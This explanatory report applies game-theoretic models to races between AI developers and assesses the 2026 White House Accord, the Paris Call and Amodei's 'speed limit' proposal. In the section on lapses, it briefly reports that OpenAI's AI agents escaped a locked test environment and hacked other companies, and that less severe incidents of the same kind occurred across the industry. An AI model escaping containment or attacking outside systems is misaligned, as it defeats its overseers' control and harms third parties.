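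In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989), people left the work to others least often under the weakest-link rule and most often under the best-shot rule, as theory predicts. Nobody can make up for another player's low contribution in a weakest-link game, so leaving the work to others brings no benefit. The large groups studied in 1990 failed instead because players were unsure what the others would do. Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects moved one after another, which removes much of that uncertainty.

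### When one careless developer might do no harm

Even for uncontained systems, the minimum is only an approximation, because a developer that shows no restraint might be lucky. Suppose each unrestrained developer causes a disaster with probability *d*, independently of the others, and restrained developers never do. If *m* other developers are unrestrained, one developer's restraint is worth

d · (1 − d)ᵐ · V

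The factor (1 − d)ᵐ is the chance that none of those others causes the disaster anyway. If restraint costs *k*, there are three main cases:

- If *k* is below d(1 − d)ⁿ⁻¹V, restraint pays whatever the others do.
- If *k* is between that value and dV, restraint pays only if enough others hold back too. This is an assurance game, the general name for a game like the stag hunt.
- If *k* is between dV and (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)V, no developer holds back, although all would be better off if everyone did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

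The table gives the range of costs for the last two cases, as a percentage of the value of avoiding disaster.

| Chance that one unrestrained developer causes disaster | Developers | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 9–10% | 10–19% |
| 10% | 5 | 6.6–10% | 10–41% |
| 10% | 15 | 2.3–10% | 10–79% |
| 90% | 2 | 9–90% | 90–99% |
| 90% | 5 | 0.01–90% | 90–100% |

If one unrestrained developer is very likely to cause a disaster, developers face an assurance game almost regardless of how much they give up through restraint. If each one adds only a modest risk, they face an assurance game only when what they give up falls within a narrow range, and adding developers mostly widens the range that produces a prisoner's dilemma. The two conditions for applying the theory therefore tend to hold or fail together, and both are most plausible when developers believe that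 a single unrestrained project would probably be disastrous.

### Assurance game or prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A forum post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, illustrates this with nuclear weapons. A state loses 1 by building them and takes 2 from its opponent if it alone builds. Its payoff is therefore 1 if it alone builds, 0 if neither does, −1 if both do and −2 if only its opponent does. Both states build and end up worse off than if neither had, even though there are only two of them and neither makes an error. If AI development has this structure, neither noise nor group size is needed to explain a lack of restraint.

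*Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) attributes defection in a stag hunt to fear that a partner will not cooperate, and defection in a prisoner's dilemma to both fear and greed. It also quotes David Hume, who thought it "difficult, and indeed impossible, that a thousand persons should agree" on such a joint action. Hume's point concerns numbers and trust, which are also the subject of the minimum-effort game.

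Askell and colleagues compare the expected values of cooperating and defecting for a company that is unsure what its rival will do. Their condition implies a minimum level of trust. Let *x* be what a company loses by cooperating with a rival that defects, compared with defecting too. Let *y* be what it gains by cooperating with a rival that cooperates, compared with defecting. If both are positive, cooperation pays when the chance that the rival cooperates is greater than

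x / (x + y)

In the two-player, two-effort game, this is again the effort cost. In a prisoner's dilemma, *y* is negative, so even complete trust is not enough to make restraint the better choice.

#### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Askell and colleagues describe how a race to the bottom could start. One company cuts safety spending to move faster. Its rivals can then expect to finish lower, which gives them a reason to cut their own safety spending. They conclude that such a race has "a single equilibrium" in which much of the value of cooperation is lost.

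Dasdan argues that racing is plausibly a developer's better choice whether or not its competitors hold back, because racing may capture the whole market if they do, and holding back may make the developer obsolete if they don't. Dasdan presents these as informal arguments and warns that, with more than two developers, comparing universal restraint with universal racing is not enough to establish this. Racing must be the better choice for each developer against every combination of choices by the others.

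#### The case for an assurance game

In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Katzke and Futerman reach the opposite conclusion about states racing to build superintelligence. They call the race a trust dilemma, in which both states prefer joint restraint, but each would rather race if the other does. It has two equilibria, one with restraint and one without. They consider the dangers of a race extreme, but their analysis requires only that states mildly prefer joint restraint. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues likewise argue that self-interest could lead countries towards a moratorium.

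Askell and colleagues also give reasons to doubt their own pessimistic scenario. It assumes at least a moderate advantage from being first, but later entrants in many industries do well by learning from the leader's research and mistakes. Companies also deal with each other repeatedly, and the threat of retaliation can make a repeated prisoner's dilemma more like a stag hunt. A stag hunt is easier to solve because any change that would solve a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, while the reverse is not true.

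#### Where the two sides disagree

The disagreement depends largely on what a developer expects to happen if it races alone and wins. Some common arguments for restraint do not address this. For example, Dasdan notes that nobody knows in advance who would win an AI race. This makes racing less attractive when every developer races, but a developer whose rivals have all stopped has much less reason to worry about losing. The argument that leads may be short-lived is more relevant, because a brief lead makes racing alone less rewarding. The most important argument is that a disaster would also harm the developer that caused it, but this deters only developers that consider a disaster likely.

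Developers probably differ in whether they would hold back if the others did, so they may not all be playing the same game. One that is confident in its own safety work may prefer to race even if the others hold back. If safety depends on the least restrained developer, one such developer is enough to undermine it. If each of five developers independently has a 10% chance of preferring to race, the chance that at least one does is 41%. An observer using the logit model could treat these unknown preferences as noise, but better information about the others would not change the mind of a developer that prefers to race.

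### Formal models of AI races

Several of the AI-race models discussed here vary the number of developers, and some include noisy imitation, but none solves for the logit equilibrium of a minimum-effort game.

#### Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *K* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. (The paper uses µ for *K*, but this report uses µ for noise.) The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race, then succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team gets 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, and 0 after a disaster, so *e* measures enmity between teams.

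Suppose first that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε has two effects:

1. It raises the team's chance of winning by ε/K. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times *e*, so the expected gain is ε·se/K.
2. It makes disaster more likely by ε if the team wins anyway, which happens one time in *n*. The expected loss is ε/n.

The two balance when *s* equals *K*/(*en*), so the chance of disaster is 1 − *K*/(*en*), or zero if *K* is at least *en*. When *K* and *e* are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50% for two teams, 80% for five and 90% for ten.

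Every team in this model chooses its best option, so any corner-cutting results from incentives. All the teams would do better if all were completely safe, but when *K* is below *en*, each gains by cutting corners.

The result is nevertheless very similar to one from the logit model. If *c* is e/K, the chance of winning that a fully safe team gives up per unit of safety, then complete safety is an equilibrium only when cn is at most 1. In both models, a randomly chosen player determines the group's result one time in *n* but gives something up for its restraint every time. Random capabilities make it uncertain which team will matter, as random errors do in the logit model. Once cn exceeds 1, however, safety in the race falls gradually, as 1/(cn), instead of collapsing.

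More information usually makes the race more dangerous. If teams know everyone's capability, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, capped at complete safety. Leads tend to shrink as teams are added, so the danger again rises with *n*.

If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the chance of disaster, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With *e* at 0.5 and *K* at 2, the chance of disaster rises from 19% with two teams to 44% with five, but with *K* at 6 it falls from 2.1% to 0.5%. The chance of disaster in this model depends on how careful the winner is, and the winner is certain to be the least careful team only if all teams are equally capable.

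#### Han and colleagues

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds. Safe teams give up some payoff and move at speed 1, while unsafe teams move at a higher speed *s*. The first team to finish wins a large prize, and teams that tie share it. A team that is always unsafe loses everything with probability *p*. Teams tend to imitate more successful teams, with probabilities given by the logit formula, and occasionally try another strategy, rather than calculating a best reply.

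If the prize is large and close, all teams together do better with safety when *p* is above 1 − 1/s, whatever their number. But safe behavior prevails in the long run only if

p > 1 − 1/(n · Hₙ · s)

where Hₙ is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Han and colleagues explain the effect of *n* by the greater chance that a larger group contains at least one unsafe team, which then wins the race. The prize therefore follows a weakest-link rule, since safe teams receive a share only if every team is safe.

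We can also use their payoffs to find out which game the teams are playing. A team gets 1/*n* of the prize if all are safe. If it alone is unsafe, it gets the whole prize with probability 1 − *p*, and gets it *s* times as fast. Universal safety is therefore an equilibrium only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(*ns*). The table gives the results for *s* = 1.5.

| Teams | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game, but unsafe behavior prevails | Safe behavior prevails |
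|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | p from 33% to 67% | 67% to 78% | Above 78% |
| 3 | 33% to 78% | 78% to 88% | Above 88% |
| 5 | 33% to 87% | 87% to 94% | Above 94% |
| 10 | 33% to 93% | 93% to 98% | Above 98% |

Group size matters mostly because more cases become prisoner's dilemmas as *n* rises. Each extra team reduces a safe team's expected share of the prize, while the prize for racing alone stays the same. Random changes of strategy matter mainly in the assurance range, where they determine which of two equilibria lasts longer. The thresholds in the last column hold for any degree of noise in imitation.

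These results apply when the prize is near. If it is very distant, the benefits of each round matter more, and safe behavior can prevail even where risk-taking would make the teams better off. In the short race, the results change little if disasters also hurt safe rivals, probably because safe teams already earn almost nothing when an unsafe team wins.

#### Experiments with the same race

Domingos and Han tested a two-player version with people in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the planned comparison between the two higher levels of risk showed no clear difference. Exploratory analysis linked unsafe choices to the opponent's last action, the player's own first action, and whether the player was ahead or behind. A player who takes more risks after falling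 behind is responding to the race itself, and a minimum-effort game has no equivalent of that race.

Pham and colleagues extended the race to groups of up to five language-model players. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with group size, and the pattern differed between models. Some models could recall the rules but made mistakes tracking the state of the race or calculating payoffs, so their choices are weak evidence about strategic reasoning.

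The design also confounds group size with the relative cost of safety, because the players divide a fixed benefit of 4 per round. If all choose the safe action, which costs 1, each earns 1 per round in a pair, nothing in a group of four and −0.2 in a group of five.

Players have a strong incentive to race even in pairs. Against a rival who always plays safe, one unsafe round wins the whole prize of 100 instead of half. In a nine-round race, that round adds only a 10% chance of losing everything, even at the highest risk setting. Unless the rival is likely to retaliate, the game is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to a stag hunt.

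#### Models of two countries

Some of the newer work models races between two states, so it cannot show what happens as *n* rises. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) treats the United States and China as the two main actors. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) also formally models the race. Dasdan reports that, despite the paper's title, its game is a prisoner's dilemma for only some parameter values and a coordination game for others. Which description fits therefore depends on the size of the payoffs, even within one model.

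#### LaCroix and Mohseni

The model in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons* (LaCroix and Mohseni, 2020) is the closest of these to a minimum-effort game. It divides a population of 100 into groups of up to 20, whose members decide whether to follow an ethical norm. Following the norm costs a member a fraction *c* of their endowment. If too few members follow it, everyone in the group loses a fraction *m* of their endowment with probability *r*. As in the model of Han and colleagues, people copy others with probabilities given by the logit formula, and they sometimes switch at random.

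LaCroix and Mohseni find that cooperation becomes less likely as groups grow or the cost rises, and more likely as the perceived risk and size of the loss increase. Depending on these values, either universal defection is the only stable state or a mixture of cooperators and defectors is also stable.

A member's choice affects the result only if the group is exactly one cooperator short without it. If success requires a majority, the chance of this is at most 50% in a group of three, 38% in a group of five and 19% in a group of nineteen. Members of large groups therefore have less reason to cooperate, because their choice seldom matters. This effect comes from incentives and would remain if nobody made errors. LaCroix and Mohseni report that the direction of selection is the same at any noise level short of complete randomness, although noise affects how long the population spends near each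 stable state.

They state that the advantage of cooperation falls steadily with group size, but rounding the required number of cooperators up to a whole number creates exceptions. If at least half the members must cooperate, groups of three and four both need two cooperators. When 20% of the population cooperates, a member's choice is decisive 32% of the time in a group of three and 38% in a group of four.

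If success requires *every* member to cooperate, the model becomes the two-effort minimum game, with an effort cost of c/(rm). Full cooperation is then an equilibrium in a group of any size if this cost is below 1, and larger groups do worse only because members must be more confident in one another. LaCroix and Mohseni's proofs don't cover this case because they assume that a group can succeed with at least one defector.

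## What the models imply for agreements among many AI developers

Suppose one unrestrained AI developer can undo the restraint of all the others, and each prefers to hold back if the others do. An agreement then depends on how reliable its members are and how reliable they believe one another to be. Nobody has measured the effort cost, error parameter or lapse rates of real developers, so the values given here are illustrations.

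### How reliable developers would have to be

A lapse is any failure to hold back, deliberate or not. The highest lapse rate at which holding back is still worthwhile is again 1 − c^(1/(n − 1)).

| Developers | c = 0.25 | c = 0.5 | c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 24% | 13% | 4.4% |
| 16 | 8.8% | 4.5% | 1.5% |

Six companies signed the White House Accord of September 2026. Adding the other companies that signed the Paris Call in November and a couple of Chinese developers would bring the group to about sixteen.

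The lapse rate has to cover the agreement's full duration. A developer with a 1% chance of lapsing each month has a 21% chance of lapsing within two years. With an effort cost of 0.25, that rate is just under the limit for six developers and more than twice the limit for sixteen.

The table also assumes that developers either hold back or don't. If they can reduce their restraint in small steps, the threshold from the continuous logit model, cn = 1, applies instead, and it is much stricter. Six developers with a cost of 0.25 have a cn of 1.5, so their restraint would fall to the lowest level when there is little noise, even though the table allows each of them to lapse almost a quarter of the time. To stay below the threshold, the cost would have to be under 0.17 for six developers and under 0.063 for sixteen.

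An agreement should therefore be more likely to hold if it consists of rules that a developer either keeps or breaks, such as a 60-day waiting period. But such a rule helps only if the other members react to small breaches. If nobody objects when a developer waits 55 days, developers can again choose how much to comply.

### Lowering the cost of restraint

In the earlier example with rivalry (V = 10, k = 2, and *L* and *A* both 3), restraint paid only if the chance that all the others held back was above 50%. Now suppose that every developer that races also pays a penalty *P*, whatever the others do. The required chance becomes

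(k + L − P) / (V − A + L)

A penalty of 2.5 for racing cuts the confidence a developer needs that the others will show restraint from 50% to 25%. With a penalty above 5, restraint is the better choice even for a developer that expects everyone else to race, so the developers no longer need to trust one another. These figures are expected penalties, so a fine of 10 that regulators impose on one offender in four counts as 2.5.

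The effort cost *c* is the ratio of a measure's cost to its safety benefit, so a cheap measure can still have a high *c*. A rule that costs developers half as much as another but adds only half as much safety has the same *c*.

### Fewer decisive developers

Reducing the number of developers from sixteen to six has the same effect on the tolerable lapse rate as cutting the effort cost from 1/2 to 1/8. But *n* is the number of developers that could cause the harm, whether or not they have signed an agreement, so leaving a difficult company out does not reduce *n*.

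One developer outside an agreement can remove the members' incentive to hold back. If six members each lapse 2% of the time, any one of them has a 90% chance that the other five hold back. An outsider that races half the time lowers the chance that everyone else holds back to 45%. With an effort cost of 1/2, restraint is worthwhile only if that chance is above 50%, so none of the six would still benefit from holding back.

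Export controls on advanced chips and better protection against the theft of models could keep *n* small. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, favors export controls alongside talks with China. The two may conflict, since controls that slow Chinese developers could also make China less willing to join an agreement.

Another approach is to build defenses that can absorb a lapse, which makes the group safer at any given lapse rate. If sixteen developers each lapse 5% of the time and a single lapse is enough for disaster, the group avoids it 44% of the time. If it takes two lapses, the group avoids it 81% of the time. The drawback is that such defenses also give developers a reason to lapse more, because each one's restraint then matters only when exactly one other has lapsed. If the others each lapse 1% of the time, that happens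 13% of the time, so a developer with an effort cost of 0.25 would do better to leave restraint to the others.

### Rarer and less feared lapses

Verification can make lapses rarer, and it can also show developers that lapses are already rare. Suppose each of six developers lapses 2% of the time, but the others believe the rate is 15%. Each developer then puts the chance that the other five all hold back at 44%, when it is actually 90%. With an effort cost of 1/2, this mistaken belief would lead all six to give up restraint. An audit could save the agreement by correcting the belief, even if it did not make lapses any rarer.

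But false alarms also become more likely as the group grows. If inspectors wrongly accuse 2% of compliant developers of a lapse, a member of a group of sixteen has a 26% chance of hearing at least one false report about the other fifteen. A large agreement therefore needs a way to check accusations before members respond to them.

Clear rules help for a similar reason. Without them, one developer may mistake another's different interpretation of the agreement for a lapse.

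### Why early confidence matters

In the two-effort logit model with an effort cost of 0.25 and μ = 0.1, six developers move toward restraint if each starts by holding back more than about 84% of the time. With sixteen developers, each must start above about 96%. A group of either size that starts above its threshold ends up with almost no lapses, so most of the difficulty is in starting high enough.

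The next table gives long-run restraint in Crawford's model for different values of *S*, the total disagreement over all rounds. It uses a scale from 1 to 7, a starting average of 5.5 and, as before, a weight of 0.25 on the last result.

| | Six developers | Sixteen developers |
|---|---|---|
| S = 10 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| S = 10, starting average one unit higher | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| S = 5 | 3.9 | 3.3 |

Halving the disagreement has a larger effect here than raising the starting average by one unit, especially in the larger group. Developers are likely to agree sooner if they all see the same reliable evidence of who is complying. The evidence also has to arrive early, because members who have already given up restraint do not resume it just because they stop disagreeing.

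### Where the two models lead to different advice

If the continuous logit model describes developers well, a burst of goodwill at a summit has no lasting effect, and only lasting changes to the cost, the group size or the noise do. But in Crawford's model, a year of close inspection might have a lasting effect if it aligns developers' beliefs before restraint erodes.

The models also have different implications for when to reduce the effort cost. In the logit model, a subsidy or penalty raises restraint whenever it is introduced. In Crawford's model, the drift does not depend on the effort cost, so a subsidy during a decline would help only by changing what developers expect of one another. The subsidy would probably do more good as part of a visible new start.

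In the logit model, new members make coordination harder only by increasing the group size, *n*. In Crawford's model, they also bring their own beliefs about how the others behave. Weber's experiments with growing groups suggest admitting new members slowly and showing them the group's full record before they join.

When the effort cost times the number of developers is above 1, less noise lowers restraint in the continuous logit model, because developers follow their incentive to cut back more closely. In a very large group with an effort cost of 0.25, reducing the noise parameter μ from 0.25 to 0.05 lowers average restraint from 0.42 to 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the two-effort version, however, less noise helps a group stay at high restraint. So reducing noise through better management inside each company may not save an agreement that allows gradual backsliding, unless something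 also lowers the effort cost or the number of decisive developers.

### Agreements and proposals of 2026

#### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reported 1,134 signatories on the first day, all from companies building frontier models. They included Amodei and staff of smaller laboratories such as Thinking Machines. A day later, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) put the number above 1,200.

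The signatories did not promise to slow anything, so the letter did not change what a developer would lose by holding back or how many developers there were. It probably did change beliefs, since executives and researchers at rival companies could all see that people in the same position elsewhere wanted the option to slow down. OpenAI also issued a statement of support, which Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He argues that without groundwork, developers will be unable to coordinate when they need to, or will have to use much worse methods.

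The Axios headline *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) instead describes the companies' position as a prisoner's dilemma. If that is right, knowing that rivals would also like to slow down does not help.

#### The White House Accord

President Trump and six companies signed the Accord in September: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary pact on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until December, when, as Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports, the companies agreed to the following:

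- By 31 December 2026, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

The Accord mainly concerns verification. Public deadlines help because everyone can see whether a company has hired an auditor by New Year. After that, compliance is harder to observe because, as Stan notes, the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The standards are also internal to each company, so six auditors could each confirm that a company follows its own rules without anyone learning which company is the least restrained.

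Under the terms, a company that breaks its word risks only its reputation for now, though Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* mentions the possibility of later federal legislation. Membership is also narrow. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or the French company Mistral, both of which signed the Paris Call.

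*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." On this reading, the companies promised more checking but no delay, which is only part of what restraint means here. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, sees less need for anything stronger, and says in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that fear of AI "is becoming a panic."

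#### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Developers that signed it promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, to build in ways to shut down models they control, including during training, and to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk." Companies and governments also promise to share information about serious incidents and to publish evaluation results in a standard format.

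Disagreement about who is complying matters most in Crawford's model, and shared results could reduce it. The qualification on outside evaluation works against this, because a developer can justify refusing an evaluator by saying that one was not appropriate. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that it sets no shared risk limits. Without such limits, members cannot easily tell whether another developer has failed to comply or just has a different opinion about acceptable risk.

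The membership is slightly unclear because Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments and nine companies, while Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies. The absence of the United States, China, Google and Meta matters more than this discrepancy. By either count, Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies in both the Accord and the Paris Call. A company that signed only one of these agreements has no promise from several of the developers it would have to rely on.

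#### Amodei's proposal

In September, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators embedded in each company, common limits among developers in democratic countries, and coordination with other governments, including China's. The evaluators would have access similar to an employee's and would report incidents. Amodei calls embedding them the key step for making commitments verifiable and compares them to bank supervisors, who sometimes work inside the banks.

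*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and wider pacing of development. The speed limit would make a company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a new frontier model to help build later ones.

This plan affects every term in the model. A law would bind every developer in its jurisdiction, so a company that held back would lose less to domestic rivals. Embedded evaluators should make lapses rarer and easier to see. A fixed waiting period also makes it clear whether a company has complied. The main gap is that a US law would not cover developers in China. Amodei opposes a complete halt to development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

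Anthropic has adopted a shorter version alone. It will wait 14 days rather than 60, and has also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The newspaper attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competition. We would expect a shorter wait both in a minimum-effort game, where going far beyond the others wastes most of the effort, and in a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't infer from this choice which game the companies are in.

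Critics have attacked the proposal from several directions:

- **It is too slow to matter.** Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving near a canyon in thick fog, where the driver must stop and not just slow down. If that is right, an agreement could coordinate perfectly and still fail, because its agreed minimum is too low.
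- **It buys little time.** Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37, because research continues with the previous model. Amodei had hoped for an extra year or two.
- **It comes from a company that is racing.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic leads by example on safety while pushing its rivals to race faster toward superintelligence. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is currently ahead.
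- **Companies need no new regime.** Sacks says that laboratories can slow down on their own and that product liability should discipline them, as Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports.

The effort cost may also rise with the length of the wait. In Gould and Bostock's figures, each of the first 14 days of waiting adds about 2.6 days of delay, while each of the next 46 adds about 1.9. If every day of waiting costs a company the same, and safety grows in proportion to the delay, the effort cost of the later days is roughly a third higher. A longer wait might then be more useful but harder to agree on.

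Sacks's first point is weak in a minimum-effort game, because a company can slow down alone but cannot raise the minimum alone. The point about liability is stronger, because liability penalizes careless developers whatever the others do. But a disaster could cost far more than the company responsible could pay. Amodei wants both liability and regulation, and Mowshowitz agrees.

### Objections to using the models

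#### Developers are organizations that deliberate and talk

A large company's decision to race would involve many people and long discussion, so it should be much less random than a student's choice in an experiment. Executives also know one another and can explain their plans. In a pure minimum-effort game, they would have no reason to lie, because a player who intends low effort gains nothing from the others' high effort.

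This is a reasonable objection to treating major decisions as noise, but a company can decide to hold back and still fail to do so. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies, according to Axios. Anthropic used part of its recent delay to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, The Straits Times reports. Small failures also compound within a company. If restraint depends on ten procedures that each work 99% of the time, the company lapses 9.6% of the time, above the limit for sixteen developers with an effort cost of 0.25.

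Rivalry also makes talk less useful, because a developer that gains from racing alone has a reason to promise restraint and then break the promise. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Weber remarks that large laboratory groups struggle even when members can talk, which is another reason for caution. However, students in a laboratory have far less time to build trust than developers do.

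#### Errors may share a cause

Frontier developers use similar methods and hire from the same small pool of people, so their lapses may not be independent. Amodei reports incidents across the industry that were similar to OpenAI's but less severe, including some at Anthropic.

Suppose each developer lapses 10% of the time. In one case, the lapses are independent. In the other, a shared flaw, such as a blind spot common to their safety tests, has an 8% chance of making all of them lapse at once. When it doesn't, each lapses independently about 2.2% of the time, so each developer's overall rate is still 10%.

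| | Independent lapses | Mostly shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| All 5 others hold back | 59% | 82% |
| All 15 others hold back | 21% | 66% |
| All 6 developers lapse together | One in a million | 8% |

With an effort cost of 0.25, sixteen developers should give up restraint in the first case and keep it in the second. The simple formula can therefore greatly underestimate restraint in large groups. But shared causes make it more likely that all the developers fail at once, leaving no careful developer to notice the problem or limit the damage.

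Making one company more careful does little against a flaw that all the companies share. Using different tests and auditors would help more. The Paris Call's common evaluation methods make developers easier to compare, but they could also cause every developer to miss the same problems. So could a single auditing firm hired by all six members of the Accord.

Lapses can also be correlated because one causes another. If a company starts racing because it sees a rival racing, their lapses will be correlated, but the group gains none of the protection shown in the table, because the first lapse has already done the damage.

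#### Developers can see and answer one another's moves

Real developers release models over many years rather than choosing once in secret, and they can follow a good example or retaliate against a bad one. Suppose six developers move one after another, and each has a 15% chance of lapsing even when it means to hold back. If the effort cost is 1/2, holding back is worthwhile only when the chance that all the others will do so is above 50%. For the first developer that chance is only 44%, so it has no reason to go first. If it holds back anyway, the second needs only the remaining four to hold back, and the chance of that is 52%. The chance rises for each later developer, so everyone after the first has a reason to follow.

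One company willing to take an early loss could thus lead others to show restraint, one after another. This is the best argument for unilateral steps such as Anthropic's 14-day wait. Amodei says an example might also spread through hiring, when new recruits tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and those companies become more interested in it. Such effects reduce what a company loses by showing restraint. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name the practice just to fit in, which would mislead rivals about its importance.

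The chain depends on developers seeing each move and trusting that it will last. Outsiders can see a product release, but they cannot easily see the training and internal use that a waiting period restricts. In a larger group, a developer that abandons restraint to punish one rival also lowers the minimum for all the others. And if the first lapse causes the disaster, the other developers have no chance to respond.

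#### Developers differ in size and position

The formula gives every developer the same cost and lapse rate. Small laboratories with weak models may not count toward *n*, but differences among the developers that do count make coordination harder.

Suppose six developers each lapse 5% of the time, so each faces a 77% chance that the other five all hold back. Five have an effort cost of 0.25 and the sixth has a cost of 0.8. The sixth gives up restraint because 77% is less than 80%, and the other five then have no reason to continue, even though the average cost is only 0.34. Help or penalties should therefore go first to the developer with the most to lose from holding back, even if it is not the largest or most dangerous one.

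As Karpf's point about Anthropic's lead suggests, a rule that slows every company equally may preserve the current ranking, which suits the leader better than the companies trying to catch up. The companies behind could therefore lose more by slowing down, and they have reason to suspect the leader's motives. An evaluator independent of all the companies could ease that suspicion, but it could not remove the difference in losses.

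#### Nobody has measured the cost or the noise

In the first table, the tolerable lapse rate for sixteen developers is 8.8% at one plausible cost and 1.5% at another. We therefore cannot use the models to determine whether six developers are too many for a stable agreement, or how long a waiting period they could sustain.

The Straits Times reports that the safety nonprofit METR found Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, which suggests that a company gives up a lot by waiting to use its newest model. But this effort cost also depends on how much safety the wait brings, and developers disagree about that.

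Lapse rates may be easier to learn about if companies report incidents as they have promised, but the samples will still be small. If one of six companies lapsed in a year, the best estimate of the annual rate would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from less than 1% to 64%. That range includes every limit in the table for six developers.

The direction of the effects is less uncertain than their size. With independent lapses at a fixed rate, adding a decisive developer always makes restraint harder to justify, and a higher effort cost always raises the reliability that restraint requires. Policymakers can therefore choose between two versions of an agreement without knowing the exact values, unless one is better on one term and worse on another. For example, choosing between a wider agreement with weaker checks and a narrow one with strong checks would require measurements that nobody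 has yet made.
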